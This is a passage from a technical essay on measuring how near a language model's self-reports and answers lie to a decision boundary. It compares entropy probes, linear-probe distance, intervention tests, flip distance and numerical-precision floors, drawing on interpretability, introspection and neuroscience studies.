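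The self-reports can still be consistently wrong. A model might say in ten runs that it would help and then refuse in ten runs. The entropy is zero for both the reports and the behaviour, yet every report is false. To find such errors, the experimenter has to use the behaviour to measure the distance to the boundary, then check whether the report and the behaviour fall on the same side. The entropy of the reports would measure only how consistently the model gives the same report.

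Questions about an activation are more like the one about the footballer. The activation determines the correct answer, and a model can misreport it in every run.

### Predicting the entropy from one pass

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Semantic Entropy Probes* by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For each training question, they stored an activation from one response, sampled ten more responses and calculated their semantic entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy groups and trained the probe to predict each question's group from its stored activation.

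The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well using the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The researchers also gave one model passages that contained the answers. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

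Some of the highest scores probably reflect the format of the questions. One dataset contained many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues think the probe could score well there just by recognising such questions. An experimenter who mixes yes-or-no self-reports with open-ended ones would have the same problem.

The probes were worse at detecting wrong answers than the sampled entropy they were trained to predict. But in *OpenHalDet*, they did better than sampled entropy on three of the four models, with 0.81 against 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. That may be partly because five samples give a noisy estimate of entropy, but the probes may also respond to other signs that an answer is wrong. Responding to those signs would help detect errors but make the probe's output a less faithful measure of spread.

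For self-reports, the probe's main drawback is that it can detect when a request is near the boundary but can't identify which side the request is on. Requests that a model always refuses and requests that it always grants both have low entropy, so they get the same label when the probe is trained.

A linear probe is also poorly suited to predicting the entropy label, because it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse increases steadily along one direction in its activations. Entropy is then high in the middle and low at both ends, but a weighted sum can only rise or fall along that direction. The probe would have to use another feature that correlates with uncertainty, such as how unfamiliar the request is, and that feature might be unrelated to the refusal boundary.

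The ten samples used to compute a request's entropy label also give its refusal rate. The experimenter can therefore train a probe on whether the model usually refuses without drawing more samples, and so keep the sign, which shows which side of the refusal boundary the request is on.

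## Distance from a linear probe's dividing plane

A probe trained to predict whether the model usually refuses gives every request a continuous score, so an experimenter can rank even the requests that the model refuses in every run. It is harder to establish whether that ranking reflects nearness to the refusal boundary.

### From activation to distance

To train such a probe, the experimenter records the model's activation h for each request, at one layer and one token (often the last token of the request). She labels the request 1 if the model usually refuses it and 0 if not. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. This gives the score w·h + b, where w is the list of weights.

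Logistic regression, a common way to train a probe, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. The experimenter then tests the probe on requests she left out of training.

The activations with a score of zero form the dividing plane. The shortest route from h to the plane runs along w, which is perpendicular to it. Moving a distance D along that route gives the activation h − Dw/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Its score is w·h + b − D‖w‖, which is zero when

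D = (w·h + b)/‖w‖

This is the probe distance. It is positive on the side where the probe predicts refusal.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the probe has weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5. The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. The nearest point on the dividing line is (2.04, −0.28).

A score of 8 corresponds to a 99.97% probability of refusal. Halving both w and b would leave the line and the distance unchanged but lower the probability to 98%. So the probability, unlike the distance, depends on how large the weights become during training.

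The distance depends on b, which reflects the mix of training cases. If 90% of the training requests were refusals instead of half, b would rise by roughly log 9, or 2.2, and the line in the example would move by 2.2/5 = 0.44. Self-reports that switched at the true boundary would then appear biased, because the experimenter would be measuring distance from the wrong line.

### Scaling and the choice of layer

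‖w‖ is the same for every case, so dividing the scores by it doesn't change their order. Using a different definition of length doesn't change the order either. If the experimenter measured a move by the largest change in any one coordinate, the distance in the example would be 8/(3 + 4) = 1.14, and all other distances would shrink in the same proportion.

Rescaling the activations before training can change their order by distance from the plane, because training may find a different plane. One simple probe averages each class's activations and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line that joins them. If the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the boundary is x + y = 0. If the experimenter doubles the second coordinate of every activation and retrains the probe, the boundary becomes x + 4y = 0 in the original coordinates. The activation (3, 0) is farther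 than (0, 2) from the first boundary but closer to the second.

| Case | Original distance | Distance after doubling the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.12 | 1.34 |
| (0, 2) | 1.41 | 3.58 |
| (3, −2) | 0.71 | −2.24 |

The first two cases change places, and the third moves to the other side of the boundary. Nothing about the model has changed.

Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, so rescaling the activations can change which examples are closest to the plane. A coordinate with larger values needs a smaller weight, so the penalty discourages its use less. Without the penalty, the plane would move with the rescaled activations and the order of the distances would stay the same. But an activation often contains more numbers than there are training examples, and then many planes can separate the examples perfectly. The experimenter needs a rule for choosing among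 them, and the rule affects the distances.

*LUMOS* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model's activations distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. It makes typical choices in standardising each coordinate, training a separate probe at every layer and keeping the layer whose probe has the best AUROC on a development set. Standardising prevents a few large coordinates from dominating, but it also puts coordinates that hardly vary on the same scale as those that vary a lot.

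Distances from different layers aren't comparable, because the typical size of an activation differs between layers. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation of all the distances at that layer gives a common unit. Researchers still have to choose a layer, and the choice matters because two layers can both separate the classes perfectly while ranking the cases within each class differently.

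### Distance and reaction time in the brain

Neuroscientists faced the same question about what a classifier's distances mean, and they could use reaction time as an independent measure. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, start from signal detection theory, in which evidence near the boundary is more ambiguous. People take longer to decide when evidence is ambiguous, so if the brain relies on the activity that a classifier separates, they should respond more slowly to stimuli that evoke activity close to the classifier's boundary.

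The first of two experiments used 92 pictures of objects, including faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. The researchers took existing fMRI recordings (which track blood oxygen) from inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They trained a linear classifier on these recordings to separate animate from inanimate objects, then measured how far the recording for each object lay from the classifier's boundary. A separate group of people, not those scanned, judged as fast as they could whether each object was animate. They tended to respond faster to objects farther from the boundary.

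Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, repeated the test with 24 objects, using data from 29 people and MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. They calculated a new boundary for every 20 milliseconds of the recording. The classifier performed above chance from 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and distance from the boundary correlated negatively with reaction time at most points from then on.

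Each picture in the study had a letter in the middle, and in some blocks, as a control, people had to say whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. An object's distance from the animacy boundary didn't predict how fast they classified the letter. But the distances recorded during the letter task did predict how fast they judged the same objects in the animacy task, so the correlation didn't depend on people preparing an animacy response during the recording.

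In both experiments, the correlation came mainly from the animate objects. The inanimate objects showed no significant correlation in the fMRI data and a weaker one in the MEG data when the researchers averaged over time. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, still found this difference with 32 pictures chosen so that animacy was unrelated to whether an object was long or round. In an object-selective area, the average correlation was −0.58 for animate objects and −0.12 for inanimate ones. Their reliability estimates suggested that a better measure could have predicted differences among the inanimate objects.

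Distance from a refusal probe's dividing plane might track how firmly the model refuses but be a poor measure of how close a granted request is to refusal. The experimenter should therefore check refused and granted requests separately. Pooling them can hide the problem, because any accurate probe will show a strong correlation between distance and refusal rate just by separating the two groups.

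The MEG study also used the absolute distance, even for objects that fell on the wrong side of the boundary, so an animate object far into the inanimate side counted as an easy case. In an error curve, this would mix the clearest cases with the classifier's worst mistakes, which is another reason to keep the distance's sign.

Between 160 and 180 milliseconds, the classifier's accuracy was still near its peak, but distance no longer predicted reaction time. During that window, the two categories were far apart, and the objects within each had moved closer together. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the brain may not have been using the information the classifier found.

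The right boundary also depends on the task. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* (Singer, Karapetian and colleagues, 2025) correlated brain responses to 60 scenes with reaction times in three tasks. The brain areas that predicted how fast people judged scenes as man-made or natural were largely different from those that predicted how fast they recognised a particular type of scene, such as a beach. In the third task, people judged the colour of a small cross over the scene, and the correlations had the opposite pattern, perhaps because the scene interfered with the judgment.

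### A behavioural check for language models

Reaction time was valuable because nobody had used it to train the classifier. The training labels gave only each object's side of the boundary, so a correlation between distance and reaction time within one category was new evidence about distance. A probe for a language model needs a similar check. If the experimenter trained the probe on whether the model refused each request most of the time, she could test whether distance from the plane predicts the exact refusal rate on new requests, separately for those the model mostly refuses and those it mostly grants.

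Language models have no close equivalent of reaction time when they answer in one token, because each forward pass takes the same number of steps. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) instead uses the size of the logit difference between two options. The study compared pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a change in digit count, such as the change from 99 to 100, with pairs on the same side equally far apart on a logarithmic scale. The logit differences were larger for pairs that crossed the boundary, except when the two numbers were very close together.

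The logit margin is less independent of a probe than reaction time is of a brain scan, because the model computes the margin from its last activation. At the final layer, the margin and the probe's output could agree because they are nearly the same weighted sum of that activation's components.

### Asking a model to label its own activations

When a question is about an activation, the experimenter can define the boundary exactly. Ji-An and colleagues set it at the median, and models learned from labelled examples to say whether a sentence's activation was above or below it. The study borrowed its design from neurofeedback, in which a person sees a live reading of their own brain activity and tries to change it.

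The researchers used 1,200 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, half to fix the axes along which they would measure the activations and half for the experiments. One axis came from logistic regression on the moral labels. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, second most and so on. The researchers tested components as far down as the 512th, and most had little connection with morality.

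The prompt described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain" but didn't explain how the score was calculated. The researchers took whichever of "1" and "0" had the higher logit as the model's report. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the morality axis and generally higher for early principal components than for late ones.

Ji-An and colleagues compared these reports with an ideal observer, a logistic regression classifier with full access to the activations. The classifier was much more accurate than the model, so the activations contained enough information to give the right label, but the model failed to use much of it. They conclude that models can report on only a small part of what their activations contain.

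The published accuracies are averages over sentences, so we can't tell from them whether errors are equally likely at every distance or cluster near the plane. For example, if the distances are normally distributed around the median, an accuracy of 75% could come from uniform noise or from clustered errors with σ equal to one standard deviation of the distances.

The same data would be enough to plot the error curve. If h is a sentence's average activation, w the axis and θ the median projection, the signed distance is

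x = (w·h − θ)/‖w‖

The report is wrong when x and the logit margin between "1" and "0" have opposite signs. The experimenter would divide x by its standard deviation, group the sentences by the result and calculate the share of wrong reports in each group. If x were normally distributed around zero, about 48 of 600 sentences would lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the boundary. The experimenter could put each of these 48 in many prompts with different examples to see whether the model always gets certain sentences wrong or only after certain examples.

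The experimenter should also keep results from different axes and layers separate. They should measure the activation in the same forward pass as the report, because earlier examples in the prompt can change the activation.

Even a model that could read its activations perfectly would make some errors near the boundary, because it has to estimate the median from the examples. From these it can tell only that the boundary lies between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. That gap averages roughly 0.3 standard deviations with 16 examples and about 0.02 with 256. A long prompt is a fairer test than many short ones because it narrows this gap. Pooling short prompts would also make a set of small biases look like random noise, since different examples imply different boundaries.

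### Reports about competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to conflicts between what a model has learned and what a prompt asserts. A prompt might state that someone worked in London when the model would otherwise answer Paris. The researchers took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate run that asked the model to describe their content. They scored each answer by how often it appeared in those descriptions, then sorted the scores into low, middle and high.

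After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models had to predict the category of new questions without answering them. Chance accuracy was 33%. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B scored 42 to 48% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 46 to 54%. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma scored 39 to 43% and Llama scored only 34 to 35%.

The researchers suggest that Llama may have failed the pronoun task because its scores were tightly bunched, with most cases close to one of the two boundaries between the categories. Noise in the model's reports would then cause many errors, even if it were no greater than on the factual questions. Average accuracy can't distinguish this explanation from a complete inability to report the score, but plotting accuracy against distance from the boundary could.

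### Could the words alone explain the reports?

A model might label its activations correctly without special access to them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that moral sentences tend to fall on one side of a morality axis, so a model could learn the task by sorting sentences by meaning. They trained classifiers on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before any layer processes them. These classifiers predicted the labels based on the first principal component at least as well as the model did with the same number of examples.

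They also trained a probe on randomly shuffled moral labels, which gives an axis with no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy in reporting that axis fell almost to the score it would get by always giving the more common label. This fits their explanation, but the axis may instead have been hard to report because it accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, a difficulty Ji-An and colleagues had already found with such axes. A stronger test would use meaningless axes that account for as much variation as the morality axis does.

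Classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 to 57% on the factual questions from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, while the models scored 42 to 54%. The names alone therefore carry enough information to reach the models' accuracy. The comparison doesn't show that the classifiers learn faster, because they had 450 training questions and the models had 30 examples.

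Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had tried to rule out such shortcuts by changing the activations but not the text. When they injected an activation that encoded the prompt's false answer, Gemma rated that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that a model predicting from the names would also change its predictions if someone altered its representation of the names. The injection shows that the report depends on the activation, but any output of the network depends on its activations to some extent.

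An error curve wouldn't settle this dispute, because a classifier that used only the words would probably also make most of its mistakes on sentences near the median. Errors that cluster at the boundary are therefore no evidence of special access.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the textual clues from a related task, in which models try to change an activation instead of reporting it. Four models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score that they had been told to maximize, based on a hidden probe for sentiment, morality or truth. The researchers then compared sessions that rewarded opposite ends of the probe's scale.

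Half of the 120 tests used the probe's output, and half used the model's own description of the sentence. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 of the 120. All the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. Sentiment scores tended to rise over a session even when the feedback was random. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the earlier evidence of control can't exclude superficial strategies. Their result leaves open whether a model can report an activation that it can't change.

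### Boundaries that the model doesn't use

The main objection to probe distance is that training finds a plane that separates the experimenter's labels, whether or not the model uses that plane. This matters less when the question is about the activation itself, as in the neurofeedback task. There the distance is correct by definition, although the model may have no reason to represent the boundary. For a question about refusal, the true boundary is where the model's behaviour changes, and a probe may estimate the distance to it poorly.

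Suppose the first coordinate of an activation determines whether the model refuses, and the second tracks how sensitive the topic sounds. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A probe that used only the second coordinate would be right about 80% of the time. Suppose also that the model's self-reports are based on the first coordinate plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half the reports are wrong at the true boundary, but only about 10% are wrong at the probe's plane and about 4.5% one unit away from it. An experimenter who plotted the error rate against distance from the probe's plane would see a low, broad hump instead of the sharp peak at the true boundary, and might mistake part of the hump for uniform noise.

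In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations for 750 questions from three collections, each meant to test a different kind of reasoning. At the best layer, the probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the collections also differed in vocabulary and layout, and one had two answer options per question where the others had four, so the probe could have relied on these differences instead.

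When the researchers removed information about format from the activations, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance. This information included which collection a question came from, and each kind of reasoning had its own collection, so removing it also removed the label. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. The test shows that the data can't distinguish a probe that detects format from one that detects kinds of reasoning, which is still enough to undermine the original probe.

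A better control is to train the same probe on a different model's activations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used activations from a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would lead that model to give a divergent type of response, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. A probe trained to make the same predictions from the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model, which never gave such responses, still reached 0.72 because the prompts that drew divergent responses were more ambiguous. For a refusal probe, a high score on another model's activations would suggest that much of the distance reflects features of the request itself.

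When a model answers yes or no, it certainly uses one direction, which is the difference between its output weights for "yes" and "no". Each logit is a weighted sum of the components of the final, normalised activation, so this direction defines the plane where the logit margin is zero. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared this direction with the best probe's on a task about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The model's direction separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the two were indistinguishable at 4 billion.

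A misplaced threshold could make a model answer "yes" every time. The boundary of a probe trained on validity would then lie far from the point where the model switches its answer.

### Testing the boundary by intervention

The usual way to test whether a model uses a probe's direction is to move an activation along it and see how the model's answers change. Adding s·w/‖w‖, where w is the probe's weight vector, changes the activation's signed distance from the dividing plane by s and leaves the components perpendicular to w unchanged. If the model uses that direction, its answers should shift as the probe predicts, and by more than they do after adding a random vector of the same length.

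Sahoo and colleagues ran this comparison by pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, and then in 20 random directions. The targeted push scored 40.0% on their measure of recovered accuracy, and the random pushes averaged 31.7%. Five of the random pushes did at least as well as the targeted one (p = 0.286). This is better evidence against the probe than the test with format removed, though a comparison with 20 random directions could easily miss a modest effect.

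Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had more success when they strengthened the answer a model hadn't chosen. The logit margin moved in the intended direction in 67 to 85% of cases, where chance would be 50%. They counted movement of any size, so these figures don't measure how often the answer changed.

Pushing activations along a probe's direction can change the model's answer even if the probe hasn't isolated the right state. *Don't Ask* (2026) trained probes for four states, including wellbeing and focus, in eight models. Pushing activations along these directions changed the models' numerical ratings of themselves, but each rating was as strongly associated with the probes for other states as with its own. A probe's direction can also change the answer because it partly overlaps with the direction the model uses. If the cosine of the angle between the two is 0.8, a push of length 1 along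 the probe's direction moves the activation 0.8 along the direction the model uses.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a direction associated with pain into models and asked them about their state. A classifier could still detect the injection in the last layer at the point where the models answered, but their answers didn't name it. Adding the direction only at that point didn't make the models name it either. The paper notes that a route from the injected state to words might still exist, since it tested only some ways of adding the direction.

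If pushing the model's internal state across the plane doesn't change its self-report, the model may still use the information the probe reads. It may have used that information in an earlier layer, or combined it with other information in a way that no single plane can capture. Ritchie and Carlson make a similar point about the brain. If distance from the plane doesn't predict reaction time, the brain may still use the information, but in a different way than the researchers' model assumes.

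A successful push of one fixed size tests only the direction of w. It doesn't show that the plane is in the right place, because the model's answers could shift steadily along w and switch well before or after the activation crosses the plane. The experimenter has to vary the size of the push for each case to find where the answers switch.

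## The size of the push needed to change the answer

The flip distance is the size of the smallest change to an activation that changes the model's answer. It doesn't depend on where a probe puts its plane. It is the measure closest to the idea of "could easily have been otherwise", because it describes how different the model's internal state would have to be for the answer to change.

### Flip distance at the last layer

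Suppose a model with final activation h is about to answer "yes" or "no". The logit margin is m = u·h, where u is the output vector (the list of output weights) for "yes" minus the one for "no". The plane where the margin is zero works like a probe's dividing plane, with u in place of the probe's weights. The shortest push that reaches it therefore runs along u and has length

D = |m|/‖u‖

Any slightly longer push in that direction changes the answer.

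Two cases with the same margin can have different flip distances. With m = 4 and ‖u‖ = 2, the flip distance is 2. If the output vectors of the two answers are more alike, so that ‖u‖ = 0.5, the same margin gives a distance of 8. The model gives the leading answer 98% of the time at T = 1 in both cases, but changing the answer takes a push four times as large in the second case. Within one model and one pair of answer tokens, ‖u‖ is constant, so the flip distance and the margin rank cases in the same order. The two rankings can differ when an experimenter compares "yes" or "no" questions with "1" or "2" questions, or one model with another.

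The derivation ignores the final normalisation step, in which many models rescale the activation to a standard length before computing the logits. If the experimenter pushes the activation before that step, the distance for a given margin also grows in proportion to the activation's length. Dividing the distance by that length makes cases easier to compare.

With more than two possible answers, a lower-ranked answer can be easier to reach than the runner-up. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between two answers as a plane of this kind, limited to the region where both score higher than all the others. Suppose the second-ranked answer trails by 2 with ‖u‖ = 1, and the third-ranked trails by 3 with ‖u‖ = 3. Dividing each gap by ‖u‖ gives distances of 2 and 1, so the third-ranked answer is easier to reach.

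### Aimed pushes and random ones

No push shorter than D can change the answer, but nearly all pushes of length D fail to change it, because they point in other directions. Suppose that each number in the activation receives independent normal noise with standard deviation s. The margin then changes by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s‖u‖, and the answer flips with probability

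Φ(−|m|/(s‖u‖)) = Φ(−D/s)

This is the formula for error clustering, with D as the distance and s as σ. If a model's report were a reading of its final activation with this kind of noise, flip distance would be exactly the right scale for the error curve.

Noise of size s in each of d numbers has a total length of about s√d. In 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64, so a random push must be about 64 times as long as the best-aimed one before its typical component along u equals D. Even a push that long usually fails to change the answer, because its component along u is often too small or points the wrong way.

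| Length of a random push in 4,096 dimensions | Chance that the answer flips |
|---|---|
| D | practically 0 |
| 16D | 0.003% |
| 32D | 2.3% |
| 64D | 16% |
| 128D | 31% |
| 640D | 46% |

A short aimed push may be enough to change the answer from almost any starting point. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that in most networks with random weights and steadily narrowing layers, an aimed push of roughly 1/√d of the input's length reverses the sign of the output. For an input with d = 4,096 dimensions, that is roughly 2%. The theorem doesn't cover language models, which have trained weights and a different structure, but it is a reason not to treat a case as special just because a short aimed push can change the answer.

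### Which push a claim about close cases needs

On Williamson's view of safety, one close case in which the belief is false rules out knowledge, however improbable that case is. This seems to favour the aimed push. But a close case also has to be one that could easily have happened, and an aimed push may produce an activation that no ordinary change in the prompt would. Random noise is also flawed, because it spreads evenly over all 4,096 directions, while the changes caused by rewording or a different context are probably larger in some directions than in others.

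A claim about close cases therefore needs to be tested with pushes that actually occur. The experimenter could reword a request many times, record the activations, and calculate the standard deviation of their components along u. Suppose D is 2 and rewording typically moves the activation by 16. If that movement were spread evenly across all directions, the standard deviation along u would be 16/64 = 0.25, and the answer would practically never flip. If the standard deviation is instead 1, the answer flips about 2.3% of the time.

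How a "random" direction is chosen affects the result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compares directions drawn evenly from the whole space with directions that match the statistics of real activations. Pushing an activation towards another activation changed the output more than pushing it along the difference between two unrelated activations. A push towards another activation also removes part of the original, so it is a poor substitute for neutral noise.

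The layer at which the push is applied also matters. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) pushes activations at an early layer and finds the smallest angle at which the activation near the end of the network changes by more than a set amount. This angle depends on the direction of the push. The layers in between can therefore dampen a push in one direction and pass on an equally large push in another. A distance measured at the last layer would not reflect this difference.

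*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests changes to the text itself, with a control that would suit self-reports. Whenever the researchers replace a token with one chosen to cause a large effect, they also try a random token in the same position. Comparing the two shows how much of the effect comes from the choice of token and how much comes from changing that position at all.

Nearness to the boundary does predict which answers change under disturbances that aren't designed to change them. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), six models answered French questions before and after small edits. For every model, right answers most often became wrong in the quarter of cases where the top two answers had been closest in probability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies models shrunk to save memory or computation. It uses how common small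 margins are and how far compression moves the probabilities to predict how many next-token choices will change. The median ratio of actual to predicted changes was between 0.93 and 1.09, depending on the collection of texts.

### Using pushes to estimate confidence

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, used aimed pushes to measure confidence. For each token of an answer, they took the final activation and calculated the gradient of the token's negative log-probability, which points in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. They pushed the activation in that direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units and recalculated the logits each time.

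They then computed 75 features for each token. One, which they call "epsilon-to-flip", is the size of the push needed to replace the model's top token. Others include the original entropy and the average margin after the pushes. A small classifier used these features to predict whether the answer was correct.

When only two answers have any real probability, the gradient lies exactly along u, so the push has the best possible direction. When several other answers have real probability, the push points towards a weighted mixture of them, and the push needed to change the answer can be longer than the true flip distance. Epsilon-to-flip is also a coarse measure because it uses steps of 4 units. An experimenter who needs only the distance at the last layer can calculate it from the output vectors.

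Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested the method on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exams, in multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and from the harder MMLU-Pro. On average, the method cut calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) by about 55% compared with the best earlier method. For Mistral on MMLU-Pro, the error was 4.5%, compared with 17.8% and 32.2% for two leading alternatives.

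The improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones was smaller, with AUROC rising by 6 percentage points on average. On open-ended questions, one of the alternatives separated them better for the two smallest models. A larger epsilon-to-flip made the classifier more confident in an answer, but the gains come from all the features together, so they don't measure how much epsilon-to-flip helps by itself.

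The method predicts whether answers to exam questions are correct, not whether self-reports are. An experimenter could retrain the classifier on true and false self-reports, but its output would then estimate the error rate. Using that output as the distance would be circular, a problem flip distance doesn't have.

### A bound on the whole distribution

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure, the Token Constraint Bound. It estimates how far the final activation can move, in any direction, before the list of next-token probabilities changes by more than a tolerance ε. If token i has probability oᵢ and output vector wᵢ, and μ is the average output vector weighted by probability, the bound is

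δ = ε / √(Σ oᵢ²‖wᵢ − μ‖²)

The bound is large when the likely tokens have similar output vectors, or when one token has nearly all the probability.

The bound limits the change in the whole distribution rather than the distance to a flip, although Liu and colleagues present it as a safety margin for the model's top choice. With two answers of probability p and 1 − p, it reduces to ε/(√2·p(1 − p)‖u‖). At an exact tie, the bound is still 2.8 ε/‖u‖, even though the slightest push can change the answer. It rises to 6.7 ε/‖u‖ at a margin of 2 and 40 ε/‖u‖ at a margin of 4, growing much faster than the flip distance.

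With many possible tokens, the bound can rank cases in the wrong order. If a hundred tokens are equally likely, each squared probability is tiny, so the bound is large, even though almost any push would change which token is most likely. This probably explains why the bound correlated negatively with the logit margin (−0.40) over 309 varied prompts. Over 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, the correlation was 0.62.

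A stable answer can also be wrong. On one arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with a bound of 8.2 and a margin of 3.25. With a different prompt, it gave a wrong answer with a bound of about 49,000 and a margin of 11.29.

### The floor set by rounding

The limited precision of computer arithmetic affects measurements of very short flip distances. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, started from the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered the input vectors until the top two tokens were almost tied. They then pushed the vectors further in two directions, over a grid extending 10⁻⁸ either way in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which token led at each point.

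About 16% of pairs of neighbouring points had different leaders, whereas a straight boundary would separate at most about 0.5% of pairs on a grid of that size. The grid broke up into roughly 800 separate regions. The share of pairs with different leaders was almost the same when the network should barely have responded to one of the two directions. So rounding errors, which the network's layers can amplify, were deciding the result.

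At this scale, the smallest push that changes the answer is not a stable quantity. A push of one size may change the answer and a slightly larger one may change it back, so the result depends on which sizes the experimenter tries, and it could also change on different hardware. If the distance is below the floor, she can conclude only that the case is too close to the boundary to decide.

Islam and colleagues built the tie deliberately, so the 16% isn't a measure of how often ordinary prompts are unstable. Their pushes were also far smaller than any change that rewording a prompt would cause. The amount that rounding changes the logit margin is more useful for a practical estimate of the floor.

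Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this by running the same texts through a small Qwen model one at a time and in batches of 32. They compared 32-bit numbers, standard 16-bit numbers, and bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits than standard 16-bit.

| Number format | Standard deviation of the change in margin | Size that 99.9% of changes stay within | Changes of leading token in 32,640 positions |
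|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| Standard 16-bit | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

For this model in bfloat16, an experimenter shouldn't trust the sign of a margin much below 0.375. With ‖u‖ = 2, a margin of 0.375 is a flip distance of about 0.19. At a temperature of 1, the same margin gives the leading answer a 59% chance, so the sampling rate alone is enough to show that the case is near the boundary.

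The floor is easy to miss because rounding differences appear only under some conditions. With texts of 512 tokens, the same kind of test found no rounding differences at any of the three batch sizes. With 384 tokens, more than half of the positions changed slightly in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in batches of 32. Experimenters should therefore measure the floor under the conditions of their own tests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends 32-bit arithmetic for greedy decoding, which lowers the floor but takes more memory and computation.

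Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) show in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a rival token overtakes the leading token exactly when a disturbance raises the rival's logit, relative to the leader's, by more than the original gap between them. A disturbance that raises both logits equally has no effect. They compared greedy responses in bfloat16 and standard 16-bit arithmetic and found that between 49% and 100% of responses differed, depending on the model and the task.

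For one small model, 59 of 100 responses to maths problems differed between the two versions. The median margin where they first diverged was about 0.00001, compared with about 5.9 at comparison points in the responses that matched. The logits changed by about the same amount overall in both groups, so the margin explained the flips much better than the size of the disturbance did. The final number agreed for 58 problems, although only 41 responses matched word for word, so many of the flips affected only the working.

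Averaging over many small random disturbances can give a smoother measurement. Islam and colleagues estimated how strongly a model responds to a push in a direction where the correct value was about 615. A single estimate was above 900, but the average over 100 disturbances was about 600. An experimenter could average the margin in the same way and look for the push at which the average reaches zero.

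### When the boundary isn't flat

At the last layer, the boundary between two answers is a plane, apart from rounding. At earlier layers it can bend, because later layers process the push before it affects the answer. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient at that layer gives a first estimate of the flip distance, but the experimenter then has to search for the actual flip. The length of any push she finds that changes the answer is only an upper limit on the flip distance, since a shorter push may work in a direction she didn't try.

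A search along a single line can also miss the nearest change in the answer. Suppose the answer is "yes" up to a push of 1, "no" from 1 to 1.5, "yes" again up to 3.2, and "no" after that. An experimenter who starts with pushes of 0 and 8 and repeatedly halves the interval between a "yes" and a "no" will arrive at 3.2, although the answer first changed at 1. Testing evenly spaced pushes would reveal the "no" answers between 1 and 1.5 if the steps were small enough.

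The most detailed measurements of such boundaries come from image classifiers. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest push that changed the label of each of 100 small photographs. They then looked for the next shortest push at right angles to the first, and repeated this for up to 50 directions. The distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next, so each photograph was close to a boundary in many directions. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary curved towards the photograph in some directions and away from it in others. In some cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the close directions than along either.

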